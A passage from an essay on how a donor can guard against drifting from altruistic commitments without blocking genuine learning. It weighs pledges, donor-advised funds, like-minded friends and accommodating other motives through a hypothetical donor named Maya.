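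The Russian could have asked his wife for a more selective promise, to refuse him unless he gave a reason that the man she married would have taken seriously. Wanting to keep the land would not qualify, but his research on moneylenders would. She could misjudge his reasons, and he would be tempted to invent some, but she would at least be able to listen to him.

Meissner wanted to lock in a commitment to altruism and effectiveness, but was much more wary of locking in specific views, such as how much animals count compared with people. If Maya bound herself only to altruism and effectiveness, she could still move her money in C.

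### Pledges, funds and friends

Meissner's list of precautions includes a public pledge to give away part of one's income. If the pledge lets Maya choose the charities, she can act on what she learns in A, B or C without breaking it. In D, she might keep giving because she would be embarrassed to stop. Someone who has learned something should feel less embarrassed, since they can explain why they stopped. But the fear of embarrassment also gives a tired donor another motive to find an argument for stopping, and the dropout figures suggest that pledges don't bind people very strongly. The pledge also doesn't ensure that Maya keeps helping hens, because she could keep it by supporting whatever her new friends support.

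More specific pledges can go wrong when circumstances change. A reader imagined a woman who vows in 2000 never to eat meat, dairy or eggs again, only to guard against losing her motivation. By 2030, almost all of these foods are made without animals, but her vow still binds her to refuse them.

Meissner also suggests putting donations in a donor-advised fund, an account whose money can go only to charity, though the donor can choose the charities later. If Maya puts in $3,000 a year from 24 to 34, she can't spend that $30,000 on a kitchen at 40. She can still redirect it if she learns something, though, as one reader warned, not to a promising project without charitable status. Giving the money to a hen charity immediately would protect it better against drift, but she couldn't redirect it afterwards. The older Maya has less to complain about than the Russian, because her younger self gave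 away money she already had. But the fund doesn't protect what she earns after 34.

Like-minded friends directly address the cause of the change in D, though Meissner warned against groupthink. One reader recognised many of the precautions from evangelical Christianity, where people call this drift "backsliding" and take aside anyone who seems in danger of it. If the same methods can sustain such different commitments, their success is weak evidence that a commitment is right. This supports Worley's objection to shielding people from drift.

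Another reader hoped that friends outside the movement would ask questions if he stopped giving to charity. This may be the most selective device. Friends who don't care about hens won't mind if Maya has a good argument for stopping, so she has no reason to hide it from them. If she has no argument, their questions may make her notice that.

Avoiding opposing arguments does badly by the same measure. It wouldn't help Maya in D, because nobody argues her out of her concern. Suppose it prevents 10% of drift, mostly drift caused by propaganda, and 80% of learning. With the same *L* and *G*, it would be worth doing only if *q* were above about 0.92.

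### Working with other motives

One reader replied to Meissner by questioning the idea of holding oneself to a commitment. The reader thought that most people who seem to have drifted have moved into situations where altruism no longer fits so well with other things they want, such as status or belonging. People usually can't override those motives for long, so they would do better to accommodate them. On this view, Maya should have dinner with other activists because she needs friends anyway, not as a precaution against herself. Meissner agreed with this framing.

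Another piece of advice in the same discussion was to choose altruistic work that also brings friends, status or money, even if it does less good in theory. Suppose Maya could do solitary research that does 10 units of good a year for the hens, but would give it up after three years. She could instead join a lively campaign, do 7 units a year and stay for ten years. She would do 30 units of good in total through the research and 70 through the campaign.

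Accommodating other motives can also mean allowing for periods of lower commitment. A 43-year-old reader had seen many people return to old interests once their children were older, and suggested planning for such periods rather than treating them as failure. Maya could decide in advance to give less while her children are small and more afterwards. She might never go back to giving more, so she could set a date to review the decision with a friend.

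This approach is usually better than a strict pledge for preventing the kind of fading in D, because it removes some of the causes and leaves Maya free to change her mind. But it can still get in the way of learning. If the campaign gives her a salary and most of her friends, she will have strong motives not to notice if it isn't helping any hens.
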